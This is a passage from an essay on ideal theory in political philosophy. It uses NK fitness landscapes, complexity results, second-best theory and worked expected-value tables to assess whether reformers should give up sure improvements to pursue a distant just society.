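Suppose the features are arranged in a ring and each contribution depends on the next *K* features along. Altenberg explains that Edward Weinberger found a method for this case that takes a number of steps proportional to 2ᴷ × *N*. With 100 features and *K* = 2, it takes hundreds of steps instead of 10³⁰.

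The search can be harder if the partners can be any features. In *NP Completeness of Kauffman's N-k Model, A Tuneable Rugged Fitness Landscape*, Weinberger showed that one version of the model can be solved efficiently, while the version with random partners is NP-complete when *K* is 3 or more. Thompson and Wright extended the NP-completeness proof to *K* = 2 and found an efficient method for *K* = 1.

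A problem is NP-complete if proposed answers are easy to check and an efficient way of finding them would also solve every other problem whose answers are easy to check. Here the problem is to decide whether any world is higher than a given value. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Nobody knows an efficient method for any of them, and nobody has proved that none exists. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) said he was 96 per cent confident that none exists.

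Even if he is right, the search need not take as long as experts used to expect. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the number of steps needed to solve a standard NP-complete problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new method takes fewer steps, but still too many to count as efficient.

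Even reaching a local peak can be hard. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that when *K* is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. A society on such a landscape might keep improving for longer than any society has existed and still not reach a peak.

These results cover the worst cases, and typical cases can be much easier. *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes* (2011) finds that a computer can quickly solve large classes of randomly generated landscapes.

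The pattern of interactions can matter more to the difficulty of a search than the number of peaks. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) includes a "block" pattern, in which features interact only within their own group. Suppose 20 features form four blocks of five, with maximal interaction inside each block. Each block has 32 versions and on average 5.3 peaks, so the whole landscape has about 5.3⁴, or 800, peaks. But a planner can find the best arrangement by testing the 32 versions of each block separately, which takes 32 × 4 = 128 trials. If school rules interacted only with other school rules, and fishery rules only with other fishery rules, a country could reform each group separately.

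All the calculations take the contributions as given. For real societies, we would first have to find out what the contributions are, and no algorithm for searching a table can help with that.

### Step size

Page measures difficulty by step size, the number of features that must change together to escape every lesser peak. A landscape with one peak has a step size of one. The fishing village has a step size of two. From 60, it can adopt the limit and fines together to reach 65, then add weighing to reach 90. If it adopted one rule at a time, it would have to fall to 55 or lower along the way.

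Page extends his example of markets, bureaucracies and votes from ten domains to twenty to show how quickly the search grows. Twenty domains make 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible societies. If the step size is two, reformers must consider changes to any of 190 pairs of domains. If it is four, there are 4,845 sets of four domains. Each domain in a set can switch to either of two other institutions, so the reformers have 190 × 4 = 760 alternatives to compare in the first case and 4,845 × 16 = 77,520 in the second.

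| Domains changed together | Sets of domains | Alternative societies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 190 | 760 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 9,120 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 77,520 |

Even 77,520 societies are few beside 3.5 billion, but reformers would have to predict how each one would work with four major institutions changing at once.

The step size can be large even when *K* is small. Imagine twenty offices in a ring, each of which passes its files to the next. An office contributes 60 if it and the next office both use the old file format, 70 if both use the new one and 0 if they differ. Each contribution depends on only one other office, so *K* = 1. The height is the average contribution, which is 60 when every office uses the old format. If one office switches, two handovers fail and the height falls to 54. If 13 neighbouring offices switch together, the height is 60 again. It rises above 60 only if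 at least 14 switch, so the step size is 14. A planner who knows all the contributions can find the best arrangement at once, but offices that switch one at a time, and only when the height rises, will never reach it from the old format.

If features interact strongly but every interaction is positive, so that each good change makes the others more valuable, the landscape has a single peak however large *K* is.

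### Why one institution's value depends on others

The interactions described so far were assumptions. Page gives a reason to expect them in his example of a university that has to assign professors to courses, set salaries and register students. Suppose students bid for places with a fixed budget of university currency. From the prices, administrators can see which professors students want for which courses, and use this to make good assignments. Putting assignments to a vote of the professors might then make matters worse. Without bidding, administrators lack this information, and a vote may work better. Whether the vote is an improvement therefore depends on how students register, although the two choices look separate.

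Habits can also link institutions. Jenna Bednar and Page argue that people who deal with one another mainly through markets learn behaviour that suits markets and carry it into other settings. Self-interested bargaining that works well in an auction may work badly in a public office. If this effect is strong, societies that use only markets, only bureaucracies or only votes could all be local peaks, because any single new institution would have to rely on people with the wrong habits.

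The Ostroms found that the rules by which communities govern themselves depend on environmental conditions and on one another. Gaus concludes that a term such as "property-owning democracy" loosely covers a huge number of connected rules and patterns of behaviour. The *N* of a real society would then be far larger than the number of institutions philosophers usually list.

Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, calls this kind of interdependence combinatorial complexity. It means that the effect of two institutional features together is not the sum of their separate effects. He offers several examples:

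- Markets produce efficient outcomes only where people trust one another and social norms permit profit-seeking.
- A criminal prohibition commands respect only where people generally feel bound to obey the law. If it conflicts too sharply with other norms, it can reinforce the behaviour it forbids.
- Colour-blind policies may be just where races are already equal, but elsewhere they may entrench inequality.
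- Open borders and generous welfare programmes might each improve justice, while both together might put too much strain on the programmes.

Barrett separates this from transitional complexity, where one reform changes the chances of later ones. For instance, opening the borders first might reduce public support for welfare programmes and make them harder to introduce, even if the two policies would work well together. A reform can also create interest groups that block the next one, or provoke a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did in the United States. Barrett notes that Gaus's and Page's models omit this, because they count becoming more similar to the ideal as progress towards it. Adopting nine of an ideal's ten institutions could make the tenth politically impossible.

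### The theorem of the second best

Partial progress towards an ideal can do harm. Under certain conditions, markets produce an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of these conditions fails, meeting more of the others does not necessarily make things better, and the best available arrangement may break several of them. Economists call this the general theory of the second best.

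In a standard illustration, with invented numbers, a polluting monopoly makes a product for $20 a unit, and each unit does $30 of damage to people downstream. Buyers would pay just under $100 for the first unit and $1 less for each further unit. The ideal requires both competition, which drives the price down to cost, and a $30 tax on each unit, which makes producers pay for the damage. The net benefit is the product's value to buyers minus the cost of production and the damage.

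| Arrangement | Units sold | Net benefit | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | $1,200 | 0 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | $800 | 1 |
| Monopoly, tax | 25 | $937.50 | 1 |
| Competition, tax | 50 | $1,250 | 2 |

The monopolist restricts output to keep the price high, which also limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly adds 40 units, which are worth $800 more to buyers than they cost to make but cause $1,200 of pollution damage. Taxing the monopoly reduces output that was already too low. Either reform alone leaves people worse off, although the ideal includes both. The untaxed monopoly is therefore a local peak on the landscape, only $50 below the ideal.

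The theorem shows that a step towards the ideal can make things worse, but it doesn't show how often this happens. If the damage were $5 a unit instead of $30, breaking up the monopoly would be an improvement with or without the tax. Neufeld and Watson could therefore accept the theorem and still believe that none of the reforms on their list for the United States would make things worse.

### Is *K* a good measure of difficulty?

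Researchers in management and economics often use *K*, or the ratio *K*/*N*, to measure how hard a problem is. Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human search in a fitness landscape* that both measures leave out several things that matter to a searcher.

Some landscapes are deceptive, with slopes that lead most climbers away from the highest peak. Vuculescu and colleagues expect this where a system consists of modules that are themselves made of modules, as many organizations are. Each module can look as good as possible on its own while the combination is wrong. Other landscapes are neutral, with many changes that make no difference to height. A searcher there can move sideways along level ground until it reaches an upward slope, so it may be able to leave what looks like a peak.

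Computer scientists also measure the correlation between a world's height and its distance from the summit. A strongly negative correlation means that worlds get better as they get closer to the summit, and the researchers who introduced the measure class anything at or below −0.15 as straightforward. NK landscapes with *K* up to 3 generally fall into that class. So does the fishing village, at about −0.63, yet a village that starts with no rules and adopts them one at a time gets stuck immediately. Calculating the correlation also requires knowing where the summit is, so it could not help a society decide whether to look for one.

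The difficulty also depends on how the searcher moves. Vuculescu and colleagues mapped one set of scores, with *N* = 8 and *K* = 3, under different rules of movement, and the resulting landscapes had quite different shapes. For a searcher who always changes exactly two features, the landscape splits into halves with no path between them, because two changes can never turn an even number of 1s into an odd number. They also tested a puzzle built from nested modules, which has 2^(*N*/2) local peaks for someone who changes one feature at a time. They recorded people's moves as they tried to solve it and used these to build a search method that moved whole modules at once. The landscape was much smoother for that method.

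The same applies to politics. A parliament that can pass several laws as one package will face fewer local peaks than one in an otherwise identical country that can change only one law at a time. The ruggedness of a society's landscape therefore depends partly on its procedures for reform.

In several laboratory experiments that Vuculescu and colleagues cite, subjects changed about 2.5 features at a time on average, while the standard model assumes they change one. Changes of that size would be enough to get the fishing village off its lower peak, but not the ring of offices. But the subjects were individuals solving abstract puzzles, whereas a legislature needs a majority for each combination it tries.

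Field evidence is thinner. Two studies used patents to test whether the NK model describes how inventors search. Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson found that inventors rely more on intelligent recombination than on small local changes, while Martin Ganco found that the model with local search fits innovation well. Researchers have large numbers of comparable records for inventions and still disagree, so they are unlikely to settle the *K* of a whole society soon.

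This weakens one step in Gaus's argument. The Ostroms' fieldwork and Barrett's examples are good evidence that institutions interact, so *K* is above zero. Gaus infers that the Choice becomes practically certain as *N* and *K* increase. That follows if the contributions are random, as in Kauffman's model, but not if most interactions are positive or occur within small blocks. He also needs to claim that institutions often conflict, or help only in combination, like the rules of the fishing village. The examples make this plausible for particular pairs of institutions, but nobody has shown how common such pairs are.

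Existing institutions may also fit together better than random ones would. Altenberg built NK landscapes one gene at a time, keeping a new gene only if it raised fitness. The resulting peaks were several standard deviations higher than heights on ordinary NK landscapes with the same pattern of interactions, and as fitness rose, the process increasingly favoured genes that affected few functions. Societies also add institutions gradually and drop some that fail, though much less reliably. Reforms close to the present arrangement may therefore be safer than the random model implies. This argument does not extend to very different arrangements, whose institutions have never had to work together.

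## When is it worth giving up a sure improvement to head for a distant ideal?

Ideals are usually arrangements that nobody has tried. A society that heads for one may have to pass up nearby improvements it understands much better. Gaus thinks this is a poor exchange, and his case depends on how quickly our knowledge of other social worlds declines as they become less like our own.

### How far can anyone see?

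Gaus holds that we can reliably judge only social worlds similar to our own, a claim he calls the Neighborhood Constraint. Barrett explains the reasoning in terms of feedback. If economists predict that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment, and unemployment stays the same, they can correct their model. Nobody can do this for a society that has never existed, so mistakes about such societies go uncorrected.

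Mistakes also grow through error inflation. If theorists misjudge one institution, they will misjudge others that depend on it, and if they use the same model to imagine a still more distant society, they carry over all these errors. Barrett would trust a prediction about changing either the minimum wage or the corporate tax rate more than a prediction about changing both at once. He would trust a prediction about market socialism much less, and he has almost no confidence in predictions about a society redesigned to end economic, racial, gender and global injustice together.

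To illustrate with invented figures, suppose theorists have a 90 per cent chance of correctly predicting how any one changed institution will work, and that their errors are independent. Their chance of getting every prediction right is 73 per cent for three changed institutions, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty. The real decline could be slower, because a society may work well even if theorists got some details wrong, or faster, because each institution becomes harder to predict as its surroundings become less familiar.

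Barrett's explanation suggests a small correction to the Neighborhood Constraint. People get feedback from every society they have observed, not just their own. A country with private health insurance can learn about public insurance from its neighbours, even if adopting it would be a very large change. The lessons may not transfer perfectly, because the same institution works differently where people trust officials less or follow different norms. An ideal may also combine institutions that work well in separate countries but have never operated together.

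The constraint does not rule out every ideal. Laurence (2023), in *Justice in Theory and Practice*, reads Gaus as allowing an ideal to guide reform if it is similar enough to the present society to fall within its neighbourhood, and if a society more like the ideal is not always more just. The town that does best to close River Road meets both conditions, because its council knows the scores of all four worlds. But philosophers' ideals for whole societies usually differ from the present in far more than two rules.

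### The Choice

Gaus's argument has five premises:

1. A just society has many institutions, and how well each one works depends on the others.
2. The landscape is therefore rugged. Some nearby improvements lead away from the ideal, and some steps towards the ideal make society less just.
3. We can judge nearby social worlds fairly reliably, but our judgments of distant ones are much less certain.
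4. The ideal is a distant social world.
5. An ideal gives significant guidance only if we often follow it when it conflicts with the best nearby improvement. Otherwise we could do what Sen recommends and compare the available options.

Anyone who takes significant guidance from an ideal must often give up a fairly certain gain for a much less certain one. Gaus calls this conflict the Choice. In a passage that Räikkä quotes, he describes the gains we would give up as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice".

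The choice also depends on how large the gains are, how likely we are to reach the ideal, and how much risk is reasonable. Barrett points out that defenders of ideals think society should accept a loss in pursuit of the ideal only when the expected long-run benefit is large enough.

The word "often" also makes the fifth premise stronger than Gaus needs. An ideal that changed a country's direction once a century, when the country was writing a new constitution, could matter a great deal even if it made no difference to ordinary legislation. Gaus's argument is therefore stronger against people who consult an ideal every year than against those who consult it at rare turning points.

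Räikkä accepts that the Choice arises but thinks that it is often only apparent. In one of his examples, a school principal wants to end bullying and also to handle cases well in the meantime, so she sets up a committee for each task. The meetings cost more than she expected, and both committees run out of money before finishing their work. The two aims conflict only because the budget is limited, and Räikkä thinks that such conflicts have fairly easy solutions. Many real disputes are probably like this. For example, a government can help the victims of an injustice while it tries to remove the cause. But more money would not resolve the conflict where one reform changes the effect of another, as in Gaus's example with four domains.

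### A step towards the ideal, or away from it?

In that example, four letters describe each possible world, showing whether markets (M), bureaucracies (B) or democratic votes (D) decide about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, in that order. Gaus gives the market socialist whose ideal is DMDD a complete ordering of five of the 81 possible worlds by similarity to that ideal, starting with the least similar and ending with the ideal itself.

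| Social world | Score | Steps from the ideal in Gaus's ordering | Domains that differ from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMBM (officials set incomes) | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| BMMM (present) | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| DMMM (citizens vote on public goods) | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| DMBM (both reforms) | Unknown | 1 | 2 |
| DMDD (ideal) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The sure gain leads away from the ideal on the socialist's own ordering, but not if we measure distance by the number of domains in which societies differ. BMBM and DMBM differ only in how they provide public goods. So the society could put officials in charge of incomes, score 60 for a while, and then let citizens vote on public goods. That would bring it to DMBM, which Gaus places next to the ideal. The direct route to the ideal takes three single changes, and the route through BMBM takes four. If every change were equally easy, taking the sure gain would require one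 extra change and might avoid the fall to 40.

The Choice is serious only if going through BMBM makes the ideal harder to reach, for example because the officials who set incomes later refuse to give up their power. Whether that would happen is a fact about politics, and we can't learn it from any measure of similarity.

The table also has no score for DMBM, because Gaus doubts that anyone can predict how voting on public goods, official control of incomes and a market for jobs would work together. He asks how, then, the socialist can be so sure about DMDD, which is further away. DMDD's score of 100 is only the socialist's estimate, and any calculation based on it has to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

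### What odds would justify the loss?

Gaus does not attach probabilities to the example, but we can work out how likely success must be for the gamble to pay. Suppose the society can move to BMBM and stay at 60. Or it can move to DMMM, fall to 40 and try for the ideal. If it succeeds, it reaches 100. If it fails, it stays at 40. Let *p* be the probability of success. The expected score of the attempt is

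100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 60*p*,

which is greater than 60 only if *p* is greater than 1/3.

This ignores the time it takes to reach the ideal. Suppose the society spends 20 years at a score of 40 before it either reaches the ideal or fails. If we add up the scores for every year, the required probability of success depends on how many years we count.

| Years counted | Total for the sure gain | Total if the attempt succeeds | Total if it fails | Probability needed |
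|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 3,800 | 2,000 | 5/9, or 0.56 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 8,800 | 4,000 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 30,000 | 48,800 | 20,000 | 0.35 |

For a horizon of *T* years, the probability of success must exceed *T*/(3(*T* − 20)). Someone who looks 30 years ahead should never make the attempt, because even certain success would only equal the sure gain. Someone who looks 50 years ahead needs a probability above about 56%, and someone who looks 500 years ahead needs one above about 35%.

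So a longer horizon favours the ideal, as Simmons would expect, but the effect soon levels off, and the required probability of success never falls below 1/3. Additional centuries make the temporary loss matter less, but they also increase both the harm from failure and the benefit from success. In this model, the distant future therefore can't justify pursuing an ideal with less than a 1/3 chance of success.

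The result depends heavily on what happens after each choice. The next table keeps the 20 years at 40 and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Probability needed over 50 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original: sure gain stays at 60, failure stays at 40 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| The society that took the sure gain climbs to 80 after 20 years | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Failure leads to a permanent fall to 10 after 20 years | 0.70 | 0.56 |
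| After a failure, the society can move to 60 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The attempt needs much better odds if the society can keep climbing from 60, because that makes the sure gain worth more. It also needs better odds if failure could bring an irreversible disaster. But if the society can abandon a failed attempt and take the sure gain 20 years late, a one-in-fifty chance of success justifies the attempt when we count 500 years. Whether failure can be undone matters much more here than whether we count 100 years or 500.

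Adding up scores also doesn't show who bears the loss. People alive in the first 20 years live in a society that scores 40 so that later people can live in one that scores 100, and many of the earlier people will never see the benefit. Barrett notes that defenders of ideals regard some sacrifices of present justice as morally impermissible whatever the long-term gain. A probability above the break-even point is therefore at most one of the conditions a sacrifice has to meet.

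### When one reform blocks the next

In the calculation, the step down to DMMM starts the society on its way to the ideal. Transitional complexity, where one reform changes the chances of later ones, makes that doubtful. Barrett points to the interest groups and backlash that a reform can create, and also to the rules for making rules. Changing a country's voting system, or the constitutional limits on its elected governments, affects every later reform.

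Barrett therefore counts a society as making progress if it becomes more likely to reach its ideal, or likely to reach it sooner, even if it becomes less similar to that ideal for a time. These two criteria can conflict, because a revolution may be quicker if it works but less likely to work than a series of gradual reforms.

This measure could reverse the directions in Gaus's example. In DMMM, rich people control the vote on public goods. The next step in Gaus's ordering is to let officials set incomes, which would threaten the wealth of the rich, and they would already have the means to stop it. In BMBM, officials have reduced inequality, so the rich would have less power to block a later vote, though the officials might block it themselves. The ideal could therefore be reachable only through the step that looks like a retreat, but we can't tell from the four letters whether it is.

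To judge whether the sacrifice is worth it, we would have to forecast how people will respond to a reform, how others will respond in turn, and so on for decades. In his 2026 survey, Barrett gives two reasons this is especially hard. Reformers and their opponents react to each other's plans, so a forecast has to include the countermoves. Social change also depends on technology, which is itself hard to predict. Barrett doubts that anyone could have foreseen when the printing press, the telephone or the internet would arrive and how they would change institutions.

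People's record as forecasters also provides some evidence. Barrett, drawing on work by Gaus and by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the accuracy of expert predictions, reports that the most talented forecasters can do surprisingly well on social and political questions five to ten years ahead. Much beyond that, they do little better than chance. The 20-year transition in the example would be outside this range.

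But a reformer doesn't always need to predict particular events. It may be enough to know that a free press makes corruption easier to expose, without knowing which scandals will break. Poor forecasting records are weaker evidence against general claims like this, although such claims rarely show whether a particular reform will lead to an ideal fifty years away.

Barrett thinks that defenders of ideals have to know which arrangements are feasible, which of those is most just, and which changes now would bring society closer to it. If a reformer is 70 per cent sure of each answer and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 34 per cent, barely above the example's lowest break-even point. To reach the 5/9 that a 50-year horizon requires, the reformer would have to be about 82 per cent sure of each.

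The limits on forecasting apply to the sure gain as well. Nobody knows where a society at BMBM will be in 200 years, and it might even reach the ideal by some other route. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it stays at 60. If we ignore the transition, heading straight for the ideal is better only if

*p* > 1/3 + (2/3)*q*.

If *q* is 10 per cent, *p* must be at least 40 per cent. If the two probabilities are equal, the attempt is never worth it, unless success is certain either way. Defenders therefore have to show that setting out for the ideal now makes society considerably more likely to reach it, not just that the ideal is reachable. If nobody can tell whether it does, the sure gain is the better choice, because it is worth 20 points more in the meantime.

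### The case for the long view

The best argument for keeping an ideal in view is that identifying and remedying injustices one at a time, which Barrett calls problem solving, can overlook how reforms affect each other. Simmons warned that such remedies could stall or permanently block society's movement towards overall justice, and Barrett agrees. Problem solving would be a perfect method only if reforms never interacted, either in their effects or in their influence on later reforms. Since they do interact, someone has to think about how they fit together and where they lead.

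Simmons also follows Rawls in setting conditions on the route. According to Laurence, Rawls thought that reformers should look for steps that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to lead towards justice. A step with poor odds fails the last condition. Simmons and Gaus could therefore agree that society should not take such a step, but they would disagree about how often the odds are good enough.

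Laurence thinks that our ignorance helps the defenders of ideals as well as their critics. He argues that we are justified in hoping for a just society unless we have conclusive evidence that it is impossible. We know so little about which institutions could work that we will almost never have that evidence. This is a good reason not to dismiss an ideal, but it isn't a reason to accept a loss for its sake, because a goal that might be possible could still be very unlikely. On the earlier figures, hope of this kind could justify an attempt only if the society could recover from failure and had a long time to benefit from success.

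### Do reformers need the whole ideal?

Many defenders answer that Gaus asks for too much, because reformers could aim at principles of justice and leave the institutions for later. In a 2026 survey, Barrett replies by imagining three committed followers of Rawls who accept the same principles. One expects a free market to satisfy them best, with philanthropists and entrepreneurs correcting its failures. Another favours a capitalist welfare state, and the third thinks that only socialism will do. They could not agree on whether nationalizing health care would be a step towards their common ideal. Reformers therefore need at least a rough description of an ideal's institutions before they can aim for it.

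An ideal may not have to describe a just society in full. The philosopher Amy Berg defends incomplete ideals, which describe only some of the features a just society would have, whatever the rest of it was like. Describing these features takes much less knowledge than describing the whole society.

In the four-domain example, suppose the socialist is certain only that citizens in a just society would vote on public goods. That leaves 27 of the 81 possible worlds as candidates. If a society at BMMM introduced the vote, it would move to DMMM and lose 10 points. To know whether the vote would help, the socialist also has to know how the society sets incomes.

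Barrett makes the same point about real institutions. Some features of a just society are obvious. We already know it would have no slavery, for example, because slavery is a grave injustice that we can abolish. The less obvious features depend on one another. A just society might have no affirmative action because it would have no inequalities to compensate for, but if no society can remove those inequalities completely, the best feasible one may need affirmative action.

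How useful an incomplete ideal is depends on how institutions interact. If school rules affect only other school rules, reformers can work out an ideal school system without knowing the ideal tax code, so an incomplete ideal is enough. Berg's proposal is therefore most useful where a society's institutions fall into separate blocks, and least useful where they all depend on one another. But separate blocks also make it easier to improve a society without any ideal, because reformers can compare the options within each block directly.

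### Can an ideal be provisional?

Jeffrey Carroll has argued both sides of this question. In his 2016 thesis, he argued that finding the target and the path to it is much harder than defenders of the target view suggest. In his later dissertation, *Dynamic Ideal Theory*, which Simmons supervised, he defends a new kind of ideal theory. He still rejects a fixed ideal, because human theorists know too little and the social world keeps changing, but he thinks theorists should revise the ideal as they go. Pablo Gilabert also defends ideals that reformers treat as provisional, and Berg does not claim that hers are final.

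People treat most long-term goals as provisional. Someone who trains as a doctor may later switch to research, but the change doesn't make the original plan pointless. Reformers can likewise start with their best guess at the ideal, then correct it as they learn from their first reforms.

Barrett replies that a society has little reason to make sacrifices for progress towards a goal it expects to replace. He quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who warned that the steps already taken may "actually lead away from the realization of the new aim". The same could happen with each later aim. On the earlier figures, suppose a society has a 1/2 chance of changing its ideal during the 20 years, and that a change would leave it stuck at 40. Even if it were certain about everything else, its chance of success would be at most 1/2, below the 5/9 it needs over 50 years.

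That calculation assumes the society cannot recover. If it can return to 60 when it changes its mind, the required probability falls to 1/3 over 50 years and 1/50 over 500, and a provisional ideal may well be worth pursuing. Barrett's objection is therefore strong against reforms that are hard to undo and weaker against those a later government could reverse.

Barrett accepts that we should care about long-term justice, but he would pursue it by preferring reforms that make later improvement easier, rather than by aiming at a fixed destination. He compares the decision to a doctor's choice between two drugs. One has a small chance of curing the patient completely, but will probably fail and cause serious side effects. The other cannot cure the patient completely, but will very probably help a great deal. The doctor should usually prescribe the second. Similarly, the best goal for a society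 may be one that we know is not ideal.

The comparison is fair if the society has only one chance to choose. A patient who could try the first drug for a week and stop without harm might reasonably start with it. Barrett's preference for reforms that keep options open rests on the same reasoning, and it isn't a reason to reject ambitious reforms that a society can safely abandon.

### What an ideal can still do

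Even critics of ideals see some uses for them. Barrett thinks they can suggest options that reformers would otherwise overlook. One example is an economy in which markets set wages, taxes then equalize incomes, and people keep working hard because they believe in equality. Few people would expect a whole country to run this way soon, but someone who has thought about it may notice that shared beliefs could replace bonuses in a particular hospital or school. Ideals can also make familiar injustices easier to see. If we compare our society with one without gender oppression, we may notice problems we had taken for granted.

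Barrett (2022), in *Deviating from the ideal*, concludes that describing the ideal society gives problem solvers limited help, and no more than describing a dystopia would. In the 2026 survey he adds that reformers often find more practical options by studying how other societies have dealt with similar problems.

Barrett would also use an ideal to break ties. Suppose two reforms would each raise a society to 60, but the first leaves a 12 per cent chance of eventually reaching an ideal at 100 and the second leaves a 10 per cent chance. The society should choose the first. But if the alternative is to stay at 60, the extra two percentage points are worth only 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 of a point. If the second reform would raise the society to 61 with the same 10 per cent chance of the ideal, it would be the better choice.

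## What changes if the landscape moves while people climb it?

The models so far have kept the height of every social world fixed. Real heights change, sometimes before a reform is finished, and they can change in three ways.

The landscape may move because outside conditions change. A limit on each boat's catch does less for the fishing village if warmer water drives the fish elsewhere. New technology or an ageing population can also make some social worlds better and others worse.

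People's standards may change as they learn. The town council's ideal switched from one road to the other when the council gave trade more weight, though the forecasts had not changed. People often revise such weights after living with a reform.

A society that climbs may also change the landscape for others. If a town closes a road, for example, the traffic may move to the next town and change which arrangement is best there.

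Page calls a landscape with moving peaks a dancing landscape. Tim Maly summarizes Page's lectures on the idea in *Dancing Landscapes* (2020), a post from the Rhode Island School of Design. Building a nuclear bomb was a rugged problem, hard to solve but with a fixed answer. On a dancing landscape the peaks keep shifting, partly because of the climbers' own moves. Page concludes that reforms are best done quickly, before the conditions that justified them have changed. Maly agrees but warns that people too often use an emergency as an excuse to force bad ideas through. Whether acting too slowly or too hastily is the greater danger depends on how fast the landscape changes.

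### Coupled landscapes

In *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, Kauffman and Johnsen (1991) applied the NK model to several species evolving together, where each species' adaptations can change the others' fitness landscapes. Each trait's contribution to fitness depends on *K* other traits of the same species and on *C* traits of every species it interacts with. If frogs evolve sticky tongues, for example, slippery feet become more valuable to flies.

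The species take turns trying a random change, and each keeps its change if its own fitness rises. The system settles when no species can gain from a single change while the others stay as they are. Kauffman and Johnsen call this state a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory.

An invented example shows how a system can fail to settle. A large town and a small town each hold a weekly market on Saturday or Sunday. The large town scores 70 if the markets fall on different days and 50 if they fall on the same day, because it doesn't want to share its customers. The small town scores 60 if the days match and 40 if they differ, because it depends on the large market's crowds. Both start on Saturday. The large town moves to Sunday and gains 20 points, while the small town loses 20. The small town follows, and both scores return to their starting values. The large town then moves back to Saturday,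 and the small town follows again. Each of the four moves raised the score of the town that made it, but both markets are back on Saturday with the scores they started with.

Suppose the small town has built its bus timetable and shop hours around Saturday, so that moving the market alone would lower its score by 30 points. The small town no longer follows the large one, and the system settles with the large town at 70 and the small town at 40. Interactions inside the small town have stopped the chase, but the town is worse off than when it started.

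The simulations followed the same pattern. Two species usually settled quickly if *K* was greater than *C*, and took very long if it was smaller. Adding species made settling harder. Kauffman and Johnsen ran systems with *N* = 24, *K* = 10 and *C* = 2, where every species interacted with all the others:

| Species | Did the system settle? | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes, within 2,000 generations | Rose quickly to a fairly high level |
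| 8 | Not within 8,000 generations | Lower, with larger swings |
| 16 | Not within 8,000 generations | Just above 0.5, the average of a random world, with falls below 0.4 |

As a rough guide, they suggest that a system settles quickly when *K* is greater than the number of species times *C*. Here *K* is 10, so four species meet this condition, with a product of 8, but eight species do not, with a product of 16.

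So the ruggedness that traps a lone climber can help a group. A landscape with many local peaks nearly always has one close by, and a species that reaches it stops moving, so it no longer disturbs its partners. When *C* was 20, a species did better if either it or its partner had a higher *K*. When *C* was 1, species with a low *K* did better, because the peaks were higher and partners rarely disturbed each other.

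Kauffman and Johnsen then placed 25 species on a grid where each interacted only with its two to four neighbours. Average fitness was highest when *K* was about 8 to 10, roughly the value at which whole grids began to settle within 200 generations. Species with fewer neighbours did better. On larger grids, some regions stayed unchanged for long periods while others kept changing.

Countries resemble these species in some ways. For instance, one country's tax rate changes which rate is best for its neighbours. But unlike species, governments can foresee a reply and negotiate, and the two towns could agree to keep their market days and save the cost of switching. The exact thresholds also come from random contributions, so we can't use them to estimate how many countries can coexist peacefully. Still, as with the species, a world of many closely connected societies may not improve at all, even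 when each one acts to improve itself.

### How fast does an old map go out of date?

The NK model can also show how quickly outside change makes knowledge out of date. Suppose that each year new random numbers replace a share *q* of the entries in the model's tables. After *t* years, an average share (1 − *q*)ᵗ of the old entries survives. A world's height is the average of *N* entries, so the correlation between its old and new heights is also (1 − *q*)ᵗ. If *q* is 5 per cent, the correlation falls to 0.49 after 14 years, when about half of the old entries have been replaced. The result is the same for every *N* and *K*.

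A world that scored well above average will, on average, fall back towards the mean at the same rate. This matters for the market socialist, who has to choose between a sure score of 60 and 20 years at 40 for a chance of reaching 100. On a fixed landscape, the chance of success had to exceed 1/3 however far ahead we looked. On a moving one, the expected gap between any two worlds shrinks by a factor of 1 − *q* each year. The sure gain starts 20 points ahead, which adds up to 20/*q* over all future years. Success adds 60 points from year 20 onwards, or 60(1 − *q*)²⁰/*q* in total. The attempt is therefore worth making only if

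*p* > 1 / (3(1 − *q*)²⁰).

| Entries replaced each year | Correlation after 20 years | Expected score of a world that began at 100 (mean 50) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 91 | 0.41 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 83 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 68 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 56 | No chance is high enough |

If the landscape changes by more than about 5.3 per cent a year, trying to reach the ideal isn't worth it, even if the society is certain to arrive. Movement has the same effect as discounting the future, so a longer time horizon no longer does much to strengthen the case for pursuing the ideal. A reform that takes one year suffers far less, because at 5 per cent the map it relies on still has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual landscape.

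The calculation assumes that the society makes no further reforms on either path. It also treats change as random replacement. Nobody has measured *q* for a real society, but it would presumably be higher during rapid technological change, such as change driven by AI.

### The moving target objection

Critics of ideal theory call the general problem the moving target objection, which has two versions. In the first, our idea of the ideal changes while we pursue it, because we learn more about justice and about how institutions work together. In the second, the ideal arrangement itself changes, because technology, the climate or other conditions have changed. This can happen even if nobody made a mistake at the start.

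Popper made an early form of the argument when he warned that steps taken towards one aim may lead away from the next. He thought this made the method of first fixing an ultimate aim "futile".

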